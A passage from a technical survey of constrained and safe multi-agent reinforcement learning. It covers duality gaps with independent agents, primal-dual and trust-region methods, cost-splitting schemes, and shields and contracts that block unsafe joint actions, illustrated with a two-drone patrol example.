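Suppose the first drone is responsible for A and the second for B, and neither can see the other. Over an episode, a drone earns 0.75 per step if it does its duty and 1 if it skips it. If the drones skip independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the team's reward per step and its probability of violating the specification are

$$1.5+0.25\,(p+q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-p)(1-q).$$

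Within the limit of 0.1, the best choice is $p=q=1-\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.051$, which earns about 1.526. One skipped duty is enough to violate the specification, so if one drone skips, the other gains nothing by visiting its site. Separate coins don't let the drones coordinate their skips, and in 97 per cent of the violating episodes one drone keeps visiting its site.

No multiplier leads to this solution. For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is linear in each of $p$ and $q$ when the other is fixed, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where each drone either always skips or never does. With a multiplier of 0.5, the Lagrangian is 1.55 if neither drone ever skips or if both always skip, but only 1.526 at $p=q=0.051$. The dual value is 1.55, so the duality gap is about 0.024.

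The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues is for a single agent, which may mix joint actions in any way it likes. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap can be positive for a team, and construct an example where it is 3/4. In their model every agent sees the full state, but given that state the agents choose their actions independently. They call the resulting joint policy a product policy. Its occupation measure $\nu$ must satisfy

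$$\nu(s,a)\,\nu(s)=\nu(s,a^i)\,\nu(s,a^{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, where $a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. For the drones' choice, this means that the probability of both skipping equals the product of the two separate probabilities. With a shared coin, each drone skips with probability 0.1 and both skip with probability 0.1. Independent drones with the same separate probabilities would both skip with probability 0.01. A mixture of two product policies, "both keep" and "both skip", is thus no longer a product policy, and the single-agent proof depends on such mixtures being available.

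Chen and colleagues also identify exactly when a duality gap appears. For any fixed Lagrange multiplier, the team faces an unconstrained problem, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Every deterministic policy is a product policy, so the dual value is the same with or without shared randomness. By the single-agent theorem, this value equals the best reward the team can earn with shared randomness. The gap is therefore the reward the team loses without shared randomness, and it is positive only if no product policy is among the best joint policies.

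By this test, the drones' gap at $k=4$ depends on the fixed duties. One drone can patrol both sites alone for 0.5 per step while the other stays at C for 1. Only the patrolling drone needs to flip a coin, and the team earns $0.9\times1.5+0.1\times2=1.55$. The gap also closes if the second drone can see the first. The first drone schedules its visits to A one step before the visits to B, and if it doesn't appear at A for the first visit, the second drone stays at C as well. A two-step deadline allows fewer options, because neither drone can cover both sites alone and both must leave C on the first move.

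| Arrangement, 10% allowance | $k=4$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Separate coins, fixed duties, drones cannot see each other | 1.526 | 1.051 |
| One drone serves both sites and tosses the only coin | 1.55 | impossible |
| Fixed duties, second drone sees the first | 1.55 | 1.099 |

In the last case at $k=2$, the second drone wastes a single trip to B before it notices that the first has stayed behind.

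If every run must satisfy the specification, a shared coin does not increase the reward the agents can achieve. Each outcome of the coin selects a joint policy that satisfies the specification by itself, and the best of these policies earns at least as much as their average.

The separate policies also make the problem harder to solve. Chen and colleagues point out that a constrained problem for one agent is a linear programme, and that a team whose members all see the state can solve an unconstrained problem by value iteration. Both take polynomial time. A constrained team problem is non-convex because of the quadratic conditions on $\nu$, and it has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

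### A theorem that points the other way

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state that the duality gap is zero for teams. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agents may not see the full state. Khan and Subramanian allow more general policies than Chen and colleagues do, because each agent can use its whole history of private and shared observations, but the agents must randomise independently. The theorem requires finite action sets, countably many observations, bounded constraint costs and an objective cost that is bounded below.

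A one-step version of the drones' choice is a counterexample to the theorem in this form. Each drone decides once whether to do its duty for a reward of 0.75 or skip it for a reward of 1, and the team incurs a cost of 1 if either skips. The example meets all the theorem's conditions and Slater's condition. Because there is no history to use, independent drones earn at most 1.526 while keeping the cost within the limit of 0.1, but the dual value is 1.55.

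The proof fails because it treats the agents' independent mixtures of policies as a convex set on which the Lagrangian is also convex. Neither of the two ways to average such mixtures gives both properties. Averaging agent by agent keeps the choices independent, but halfway between "nobody skips" and "both skip", each drone skips with probability 0.5, and with a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5 the score drops from 1.55 to 1.425. Averaging the joint distributions keeps the score at 1.55 but correlates the drones' choices, which puts the average outside the set. If the policies may also depend on a random signal that all agents see at the start, correlated mixtures are allowed and the proof works. With that addition, the theorem is compatible with the result of Chen and colleagues.

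Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, state the same theorem and build a learning method on it. The agents compress their histories into short summaries. The criteria for a good summary do not depend on the multipliers, so changing the multipliers during training doesn't require new summaries. The agents in this model already receive some observations in common, so a designer could supply the missing signal by including a random number in the first common observation.

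### Training when there is a gap

For a single controller, one remedy for oscillating multipliers is to store the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. This works for a team only if all agents use the same joint policy in each run. Suppose one in ten of the stored joint policies misses the deadlines and the rest meet them. If two drones draw separately, at least one misses its deadlines in $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of episodes, almost twice the 10% allowed.

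Chen and colleagues analyse the alternating method for teams. Longer training removes the loss of reward from their bound, but the bound on constraint violation keeps a term that grows with the duality gap. They also propose a method without multipliers, in which each agent follows its own policy gradient on the original problem. This avoids the duality gap but introduces another error, which disappears only if the joint action values split up among the agents in a suitable way. In one of their examples, the multiplier method always produces policies that violate the constraint, while the method without multipliers converges to the optimum. In another, the results are reversed.

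A weaker target is a Nash policy, which no agent can improve by changing only its own behaviour within the constraint. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, solve a constrained single-agent problem for each agent and then make the change that improves the joint policy most. They prove that this reaches a Nash policy in small problems of fixed length, and that the agents can explore safely while learning. With the drones' fixed duties, every pair $(p,q)$ that uses up the allowance is a Nash policy. The worst of these has one drone doing all the skipping and earns 1.525, so settling for a Nash policy here loses almost no reward.

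Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, accept the gap and solve the dual problem because it is easier to distribute. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the multiplier, updates it from its own costs and brings it into line with the other agents' estimates, so there is no central multiplier. They prove that the estimates converge to a common value and that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium, and they bound how far the equilibrium may be from the true optimum. The method needs every agent to see the state and the joint action. Like Almanac's proof, it assumes that the team can get from any state to any other under every policy, so the monitor would have to reset after a late visit instead of failing permanently.

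### Updating one agent at a time

Separate policies can also break a shared limit by changing at the same time. Suppose neither drone skips its duty yet, and each calculates that it may skip with probability 0.1 if the other's policy stays fixed. If both make this change in the same update, the team violates the specification in 19 per cent of episodes. If the second drone updates after the first and accounts for its change, it has no allowance left, and the rate stays at 10 per cent.

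Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), which Gu and colleagues introduced, extends the trust-region method CPO to teams by updating the agents in sequence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, give the problem that each agent $i$ solves at its turn:

$$\max_{\pi^i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R^i(s,a^{<i},a^i)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad J_C^i(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^i(s,a^i)\big]\le d^i,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^i,\pi_k^i)\le\delta .$$

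Here $\pi_k$ is the joint policy before the round of updates, and $a^{<i}$ are the actions of the agents that have already updated, drawn from their new policies. The reward advantage $A_R^i$ measures what agent $i$'s action adds once those earlier actions are known. These advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action:

$$A_R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_R^i(s,a^{<i},a^i).$$

Therefore, if no agent makes its own term negative, the joint action is no worse than before. MACPO's theory combines this identity with bounds on step size to guarantee that the reward never falls and every expected cost stays within its limit after each round.

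In this formulation, each cost belongs to one agent and depends on the state and that agent's action. This suits drones with fixed duties, since the first drone can be assigned the cost of an overdue A and the second the cost of an overdue B. For a cost shared by the whole team, *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes a version in which each agent's estimate of the cost also accounts for the updates made before its own.

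The guarantee does not hold once MACPO is implemented with neural networks. Like CPO, MACPO relies on linear approximations of reward and cost and on estimates from samples. It must also invert a very large matrix, which it does only approximately. Zhao, Yang and colleagues report that the resulting update is often infeasible. When it is, MACPO takes a recovery step like CPO's, which may undo earlier progress and waste samples. Zheng and colleagues add that the search for an acceptable step size stops after a finite number of attempts.

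Zhao, Yang and colleagues propose a simpler method, MAFOCOPS. It first calculates the best new policy for each agent, ignoring the limits of what a network can represent. To do this, it multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor that rises with the action's reward advantage and falls with its cost advantage. It then trains the network to imitate the new policy, using only first derivatives. In their tests on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, MAFOCOPS outperformed MACPO. But it also takes shortcuts of its own, such as fixing the value of one multiplier and setting a term to zero when it updates the other.

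MAPPO-Lagrangian, also by Gu and colleagues, drops the trust-region calculation. It builds on MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the agents act on their own observations but train with a critic that takes the full state as input. Every agent improves the combined advantage $A_R-\lambda A_C$. PPO's clipping does not enforce the budget, so neither CPO's bounds nor MACPO's sequential guarantee applies.

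### Dividing the blame

MAPPO-Lagrangian gives every agent the same cost advantage for a shared violation. If A becomes overdue, the second drone receives the same penalty as the first, even if it has served B perfectly. In Zheng and colleagues' example, three robots push a payload towards a goal, but an obstacle blocks the direct route. To get round it, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. Equal penalties make all three change course, and their corrections conflict until the payload stops moving.

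SafeDiSTL divides the cost according to each agent's influence. It starts from a formula of the form "always, all of these margins are at least zero". The cost of an episode is the depth of its worst violation, which is the robustness with its sign reversed. Whenever a step deepens the worst violation so far, the method adds the increase to the cost. If the payload breaches the required clearance from an obstacle by 0, 2, 1 and 3 centimetres at four successive steps, the worst violation so far is 0, 2, 2 and 3. The step costs are therefore 0, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst violation of 3. SafeDiSTL does not discount these step costs, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

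To divide each charge, the program differentiates the robustness of the whole episode with respect to every agent's action, working back through a differentiable simulator. The exact minimum would respond only to the single worst moment, so a smooth approximation replaces it for this calculation. If $z_{i,t}$ is the size of the derivative for agent $i$ at step $t$, and $\Delta c_t$ is the charge, the agent's share is

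$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. With three robots, derivatives of 6, 3 and 1 and a charge of 2, the shares are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. Their average is 2, so the division leaves the team's cost unchanged. Each agent then learns from the shared reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its own cost advantage. The multiplier itself responds to the undivided cost.

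Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on the transport task with six training seeds and 500 test episodes per seed. The payload had to reach the goal and stay clear of every obstacle throughout.

| Method | Goal, 1 obstacle | Clear, 1 obstacle | Both, 1 obstacle | Goal, 3 obstacles | Clear, 3 obstacles | Both, 3 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
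| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian, which did slightly worse than unconstrained MAPPO. With three obstacles, the advantage nearly disappeared. The difference between 3.5 and 2.2 per cent is small relative to the standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.0 points, and SafeDiSTL kept the payload clear less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

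In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two gaps while staying close enough together to communicate. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 32.8 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.4 per cent for MACPO. The agents stayed connected about equally often under SafeDiSTL and MAPPO-Lagrangian (54.7 and 56.6 per cent), so SafeDiSTL's advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian came from reaching the goal more often.

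In the traffic task, six regions controlled how many vehicles they sent into a shared centre that must not become overloaded. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 47.6 per cent for MACPO and 42.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three cut the time the centre was overloaded to less than 1 per cent of MAPPO's.

Some of these differences may not come from how the cost is divided. SafeDiSTL's agents share one network, while each agent under MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trains its own, and these two older methods also count a cost for every step in violation. Zheng and colleagues tested versions of SafeDiSTL that keep the shared network but divide the cost equally. With one obstacle, the best version in each task succeeded safely in only 5.6 per cent of transport episodes and 12.0 per cent of navigation episodes, so the division mattered in both.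 In traffic, the version that divides the running-maximum cost equally completed more trips than SafeDiSTL, at 78.6 per cent of MAPPO's total, and spent only slightly more time above the limit. The improvement over the older methods in traffic therefore came from how the cost is measured.

This division of the shared cost uses the size of each derivative but ignores its sign, so a robot that pushes the payload away from an obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes towards it. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the divided costs no longer give an unbiased estimate of how the shared cost depends on the policy.

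SafeDiSTL covers only "always" formulas, so it does not handle the deadline requirement, which has an "eventually" inside its "always". The monitor could rewrite the requirement as "the counter for A is always below $k$", which is an "always" formula about the product state. But the counter moves in whole steps, so a slight change to an action usually leaves it the same. The derivatives would then be zero, in which case SafeDiSTL divides the cost equally. Drones with fixed duties don't need a way to divide blame, because each site belongs to one drone.

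*Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) addresses a task closer to the deadline problem, without a shared cost or central training. Four agents patrol a network of sites, and a site's uncertainty grows by 1 for every step without a visit. Each agent stores its last observation of every site and uses it to estimate the current uncertainties. A filter removes moves to sites whose estimate is below 90 per cent of the highest estimate. If no move is left, the agent goes to the most uncertain site within reach. Average uncertainty was 26.3 per cent lower than under a centralised policy. The filter makes neglect less likely but does not guarantee that any deadline is met, because it relies on estimates and two agents may head for the same site.

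### Prices that change during an episode

A multiplier normally stays fixed during an episode, so a violation incurs the same penalty early in the episode as near the end, however much of the budget the team has already used. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compares this fixed multiplier with a penalty that changes at every step. The agents are three base stations in a mobile network and 20 users. Each station may be switched on for at most 60 per cent of the 10,000 steps in an episode, and each user may change station on at most 1.5 per cent of them. A user changes station only by requesting the change and having the new station accept it, so staying within the budgets depends on both groups of agents.

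The step-level price is a running debt, which Jeong and colleagues call a virtual queue. For a station's energy it follows the rule

$$Z_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ Z_t+e_t-\bar e\big),$$

where $e_t$ is the energy that the station uses at step $t$ and $\bar e$ is its budget divided by the number of steps. The price is $Z_t$ itself, so it rises while the station overspends and falls when the station saves. The stations and users also observe these prices and can respond to them.

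The two kinds of price have different guarantees. For multipliers, Jeong and colleagues prove that the expected violation, averaged over $K$ training episodes, is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. The proof assumes that each policy update comes close to the maximum of the Lagrangian. It says nothing about the reward, so a duality gap does not invalidate it, but it also says nothing about when in an episode the agents spend the budget. For the running debt they prove that the expected energy use over the first $n$ steps is at most

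$$n\bar e+\sqrt{2(\epsilon+C)\,n},$$

where $C$ depends on the energy used per step and $\epsilon$ measures how much the policy overspends while its debt is high. The second term grows more slowly than the first, so the permitted overspending becomes relatively small later in the episode. The value of $\epsilon$ depends on the learned policy, and Jeong and colleagues could only estimate it from experiments.

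A debt that starts at zero takes time to affect the controller's choices. Suppose a station uses one unit of energy per step, has an allowance of 0.6 and gains 400 units of reward for each step it is on. A controller that looks only at the current step keeps the station on until the debt reaches 400, which takes 1,000 steps. This delay is harmless in a long episode but serious in one of 2,000 steps, where the total energy budget covers only 1,200 steps with the station on. Multiplying the debt by a constant greater than 1 before comparing it with the reward shortens the delay. The table gives the share of steps on which no station was on, with the same reward function throughout.

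| Setting | Step-level price | Step-level price × 8 | Episode-level multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% energy budget, 10,000 steps | 9.0% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 50% energy budget, 10,000 steps | 17.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 60% energy budget, 2,000 steps | 16.4% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

The step-level methods needed ten training episodes. The multiplier methods in the table needed 70 to 100, because they can update a multiplier only from completed episodes. Once learned, however, the multiplier applies from the first step. Jeong and colleagues therefore prefer multipliers for short episodes in which interruptions are harmful, and suggest starting with step-level methods otherwise.

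A running debt would not ensure that a drone meets a deadline, since the drone can visit A often enough on average and still go too long between visits.

Neither kind of penalty keeps every run within its budgets. When Jeong and colleagues tested the trained policies without further safeguards, at least 96 per cent of runs exceeded some budget under every learning method. This is partly because there are 23 budgets, and a run fails if it exceeds any one of them. To make the budgets hold on every run, they add an action mask, which removes any choice that would exceed an agent's remaining budget. A station without enough energy for another step has to stay off, and a user with no changes left may request only the station that last served it. They apply the mask only after training, because the agents learn from their violations during training.

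This mask does not need to block any actions until the budget is empty, because switching off is always possible and uses no energy. But a drone that is still at B one step before A's deadline will miss it whatever it does, because A is two moves away. To enforce deadlines with a mask, a program has to restrict the drone's choices earlier, while it can still reach A in time.

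## Blocking unsafe joint actions with shields

A shield blocks any action that would leave the team unable to meet a deadline. A program finds these actions in advance by setting up a safety game. The agents choose a joint action, an imaginary opponent picks any outcome the environment allows, and the agents lose if the run ever violates the specification.

### Computing a shield

The game takes place on the product states. Write $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ for the set of product states that can follow state $x$ under action $a$, however unlikely they are. The program starts from the set $W_0$ of all states in which the monitor has not failed. It then repeatedly removes the states that have no action sure to stay inside the set:

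$$W_{j+1}=\{x\in W_j:\ \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_j\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

The number of states is finite, so the removals eventually stop. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, and in each state $x \in W$ the shield permits exactly the actions $a$ with $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W$.

Suppose one drone must visit A at least once in every four steps. It has seven live states, because the number of steps since its last visit to A is 0 at A and between 1 and 3 elsewhere. As before, one in ten attempts to leave C for a site fails in the wind.

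| Position and count | Permitted in calm air | In the wind |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | stay, fly to C | stay |
| C, 1 | stay, fly to A or B | removed in round 3 |
| C, 2 | stay, fly to A | removed in round 2 |
| C, 3 | fly to A | removed in round 1 |
| B, 1 | stay, fly to C | removed in round 3 |
| B, 2 | fly to C | removed in round 2 |
| B, 3 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |

In calm air, the program removes only one state, B with a count of 3, because A is two moves away and only one step is left. The shield therefore blocks the flight from C to B when the count is 2, even though two steps remain before the deadline. On this map, a state is winning exactly when its count plus the number of moves to A is at most $k$.

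In the wind, the flight to A may fail, so round 1 also removes C with a count of 3. This makes a count of 2 unsafe in round 2 and a count of 1 unsafe in round 3. A drone can win only if it is already at A and stays there, so no shield exists for a drone that starts at C.

The shield reduces the achievable reward no more than the specification does. Every action it blocks could lead to a state from which the opponent can force a violation, so no policy that satisfies the specification on every run would take that action. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call such a shield the most permissive shield and define it as the union of all shields for the same safety property. When one shield controls both drones in calm air, they can still earn the best possible $2-2/k$ per step.

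### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds on every run for any policy, including an untrained one that acts at random. If a run starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, and the region contains no failure states. The agents can therefore explore from the first training episode without violating the specification.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to connect a shield to a learning agent. A pre-shield gives the agent only safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent usually also receives a penalty for proposing it, so that it learns to stop.

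The guarantee holds only if the model is correct about which transitions are possible, but their probabilities can be wrong. If the model leaves out the wind, the shield lets a drone wait at C until the last step, and one flight in ten misses the deadline. If the model includes wind that does not occur, a drone that starts at A must stay there forever and earns no reward.

The model may be coarse as long as it includes every transition that matters for safety. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, suggest building one from low-resolution satellite images before a rescue mission. This model would be too crude for planning the mission, so the robots still have to learn. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the case where the engineer has neither a model nor a specification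 and the shield itself has to be learned. A shield learned from data cannot account for dangers that nothing in the data indicates.

### Why separate shields can be expensive

Suppose both drones are at C, $k=4$, A's count is 3 and B's count is 1. Each drone can stay, fly to A or fly to B, so there are nine joint actions. The five in which at least one drone flies to A are safe, and a central shield permits all of them.

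Separate shields cannot reproduce this set. If each drone chooses freely from its own list, the team can end up with any combination of actions from the two lists, so every combination has to be safe. If each drone also has to be safe whatever the other does, its list contains only "fly to A". Both drones then fly to A, and the team unnecessarily loses a step of reward at C.

If neither drone sees the other's visits, neither can rule out that the other has skipped a site, so each must patrol both sites throughout the run as if it were alone. The team earns $2-4/k$ per step. At $k=4$ this is 1.0, compared with 1.5 for a coordinated team. For $k$ below 4, no such pair of shields exists, because a lone drone cannot meet those deadlines. Seeing each other's visits would let the drones skip some trips, but it would not help with these shorter deadlines, because each drone would still have to be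 ready for its partner never to visit a site again.

If the first drone is always responsible for site A and the second for site B, each needs only a one-site shield like the one in the table. Such shields exist for $k \ge 2$ and allow the full $2-2/k$, but each drone has to rely on the other to handle its own site. The main methods for multi-agent shielding differ in how agents come to rely on each other.

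### Central and factored shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe their work as the first to give safety guarantees for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their centralised shield checks each joint action and replaces any unsafe one with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. If both drones propose to stay at C when a visit to A is due, the shield sends one of them to A. Only that drone receives the penalty, although the other could equally have gone.

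ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the shield on four grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. With the shield, the agents never collided. Without it, the same learning algorithm averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. The shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, with the largest increase on the MIT map, from 30.4 to 73.9. When the researchers used a simpler algorithm and raised the collision penalty instead of adding a shield, the agents still collided, and on two maps they learned to give up on their targets.

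The shielded agents needed 12.1 steps on average on the Pentagon map. In their comparison with HypRL, Hsu and colleagues reported 75.2 steps for shielded agents on a map of the same name. That higher figure may reflect how those agents were trained more than any slowdown from shielding.

A central shield can become too large to compute, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps. They instead use factored shields, each covering one block of the map and the agents currently in it. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join another. If either shield denies the request, the agent takes a default safe action such as staying put.

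With four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, though the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task. Factoring can also lower reward compared with a central shield. On the MIT map, agents earned 73.9 with a central shield and 38.0 with factored shields. Brorholt and colleagues add that factoring saves little computation unless very few agents interact.

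Factored shields are better at preventing collisions than at enforcing deadlines. Staying put is a reasonable default for avoiding a collision, but a drone that stays at C can miss a deadline. A shield that monitors only the block around A also cannot bring in a drone from another block.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes shields during the run instead of beforehand. Shields of nearby agents can merge, which reduces communication. Brorholt and colleagues object that these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely. For example, with a count of 2 at C, a one-step lookahead would permit the drone in the table to fly to B because the deadline has not passed on arrival, even though the drone can no longer meet it by then.

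### Splitting a central shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) divide a central shield into one shield per agent. The result must be Cartesian, meaning every combination of individually permitted actions is safe, and unambiguous, meaning each agent can work out the shield's next state without being told what the others did.

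Fixing a single safe joint action in advance for each situation is always a solution, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn. Melcer and colleagues therefore start from such a joint action and try to add individual actions one at a time. They keep an addition if all the new combinations are safe and the next shield state stays unambiguous.

In the drones' example, the algorithm might start with the joint action in which the first drone flies to A and the second stays. It cannot also let the first drone stay or fly to B, because the second might stay, but it can let the second drone do anything. The shields then permit three of the five safe joint actions, and the first drone must fly to A. Starting with a different joint action could require the second drone to fly to A instead. Melcer and colleagues describe this effect as giving one agent the right of way.

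They prove that the divided shield is as safe as the central one. In their experiments, agents with divided shields performed about as well as those with a central shield. The method would work for the drones even at $k=2$, provided each can see the other's position. They need this because the method requires every agent to compute the same safety-relevant label at every step.

However, the division does not take reward into account. Adalat and colleagues give an example with two agents who each choose 0 or 1, where only the joint choice (1,1) is unsafe and (1,0) earns the most reward. If the algorithm starts from (0,0) and extends the first agent's list of permitted actions first, (1,0) is permitted. If it extends the second agent's list first, that agent may choose either action, but the first must always choose 0, and the team loses its best joint action. Cautious separate shields would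 also exclude that action, because they permit only (0,0).

### Promises in a fixed order

Dividing a central shield among agents requires computing the whole shield first, and that computation is the bottleneck for large teams. Brorholt and colleagues instead compute each agent's shield directly, using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one component's guarantee becomes another's assumption.

Their main example is a line of cars. Each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and it must keep that gap above 0 and below 200 metres. Most cars can't have a shield that guarantees this on its own, because the car behind might ram them. A rammed car stops and can no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

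The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions. That shield guarantees that the rear car will not ram the next car. The next car's shield relies on this guarantee and protects the car in front of it, and so on up the line. In general, the agents are ordered, and agent $i$ may rely only on the guarantees of agents $1,\dots,i-1$. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every agent has a shield under these assumptions and the shields are compatible, together they enforce the whole specification. The cars do not need to communicate while driving.

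Separate shields are much faster to compute than a central one. For two controlled cars behind a lead car, with the maximum gap reduced to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200, the central computation was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. A separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a ten-car line could use copies of it.

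The guarantees also simplify learning. Once no car can ram another, a car's experience depends only on the cars ahead of it, so Brorholt and colleagues train the cars one at a time, starting from the front. With this training, the gaps in the ten-car line, added up over time, came to as little as 26,435. The total was 71,871 when cars chose at random among the safe actions, and only slightly lower with a single policy for all nine controlled cars. But each car minimises only its own total, so the result may not be the best for the whole line.

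The drones' division of duties fits this scheme easily because each drone can meet its guarantee on its own. An engineer still has to come up with the guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some promises cannot be put in order because each depends on the other. Suppose each site has room for one drone, and a drone that tries to enter an occupied site stays where it is. The first drone promises to visit A on time and keep out of B, and the second promises to visit B on time and keep out of A. Neither drone can keep its promise if the other fails to keep out of its site, so neither promise can come first. With $k\ge4$ the team could avoid the problem by letting one drone serve both sites while the other stays at C, but this is impossible for shorter deadlines.

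When guarantees depend on each other in a circle, they can all hold even if nobody does what is required. For example, "A is visited on time if B is" and "B is visited on time if A is" are both true when nobody visits A or B. Adalat and colleagues avoid this problem by checking all the guarantees together, one step at a time.

In their method, a contract gives each agent a local obligation, written in the safety fragment of LTL. A monitor tracks each obligation, and the product state now contains all these monitors. The program computes a fixed point as before, but it looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent instead of a single joint action:

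$$W_{j+1}=\{x\in W_j:\ \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_j\ \text{for all } a\in R^1\times\dots\times R^n,\ \text{for some non-empty } R^1,\dots,R^n\}.$$

$W_0$ contains the states in which no agent has broken an obligation. The set $R^i$ becomes agent $i$'s action mask, its list of permitted actions. If several combinations of masks work, the program picks the one that permits the most actions in total. A contract is certified if its obligations together imply the team's specification and the starting state lies in the final set.

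A single joint action is a special case of such a combination, with one action per agent. The final set is therefore the same as for a central shield that enforces all the obligations. The method is decentralised if each agent can also work out its own mask from the active contract and its own observations. Certification does not check this condition. The drones' fixed duties satisfy it in calm air, because each drone's mask depends only on its own position and the time since its own last visit.

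Adalat and colleagues prove three theorems:

- If all agents follow the masks of a certified contract, every obligation holds at every step, and every run satisfies the specification. The proof is by induction. If all promises are intact now, the masks keep them intact after the next step, whatever each agent chooses.
- If some contract in the library of certified contracts permits an optimal safe policy, then the best policy available under the library earns the optimal team return.
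- The team may switch between certified contracts from one episode to the next without losing the guarantee, but not during an episode.

The second theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, so the difficulty is finding a library that contains the right contract. The theorem also concerns deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. The drones' counts must be part of that state, because a deterministic rule based on positions alone cannot earn the full 1.5 per step at $k=4$.

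### Choosing a contract for its reward

A stricter contract may lead to higher reward than one that permits more actions, because it can help independent learners coordinate. Adalat and colleagues therefore choose among certified contracts with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly selects from options with unknown payoffs. The agents train under the selected contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the average return per agent is that contract's score.

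After trying every contract once, the algorithm chooses the contract $\mathcal C$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_{\mathcal C}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+N)}{N_{\mathcal C}}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_{\mathcal C}$ is the contract's average score, $N_{\mathcal C}$ is the number of blocks in which it was used, and $N$ is the total over all contracts, or 1 if that is larger. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Old results are weak evidence of how the current policies would perform, so each new block reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5 per cent. A result loses half its weight after about 14 blocks. There is no proof that this selection converges to the best contract, but a poor selection can only reduce reward, because every option is safe.

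The experiments covered six environments and 15 algorithm variants, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The last column of the table shows whether separate shields without promises could enforce the same specification.

| Environment | Specification | Contracts considered | Certified | Separate shields without promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every gap stays safe | 12,001 | 22 | possible |
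| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | impossible |
| Flatland | no train is deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | possible |
| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | possible |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can always return | 2 | 1 | impossible |
| RWARE | robots give way in the queue | 1,369 | 16 | impossible |

In Pressure Plate, two agents, the holders, stand on plates that keep doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to the goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, a holder might step off its plate, so the runner is never allowed through a door. In the certified contract, both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner is allowed to cross.

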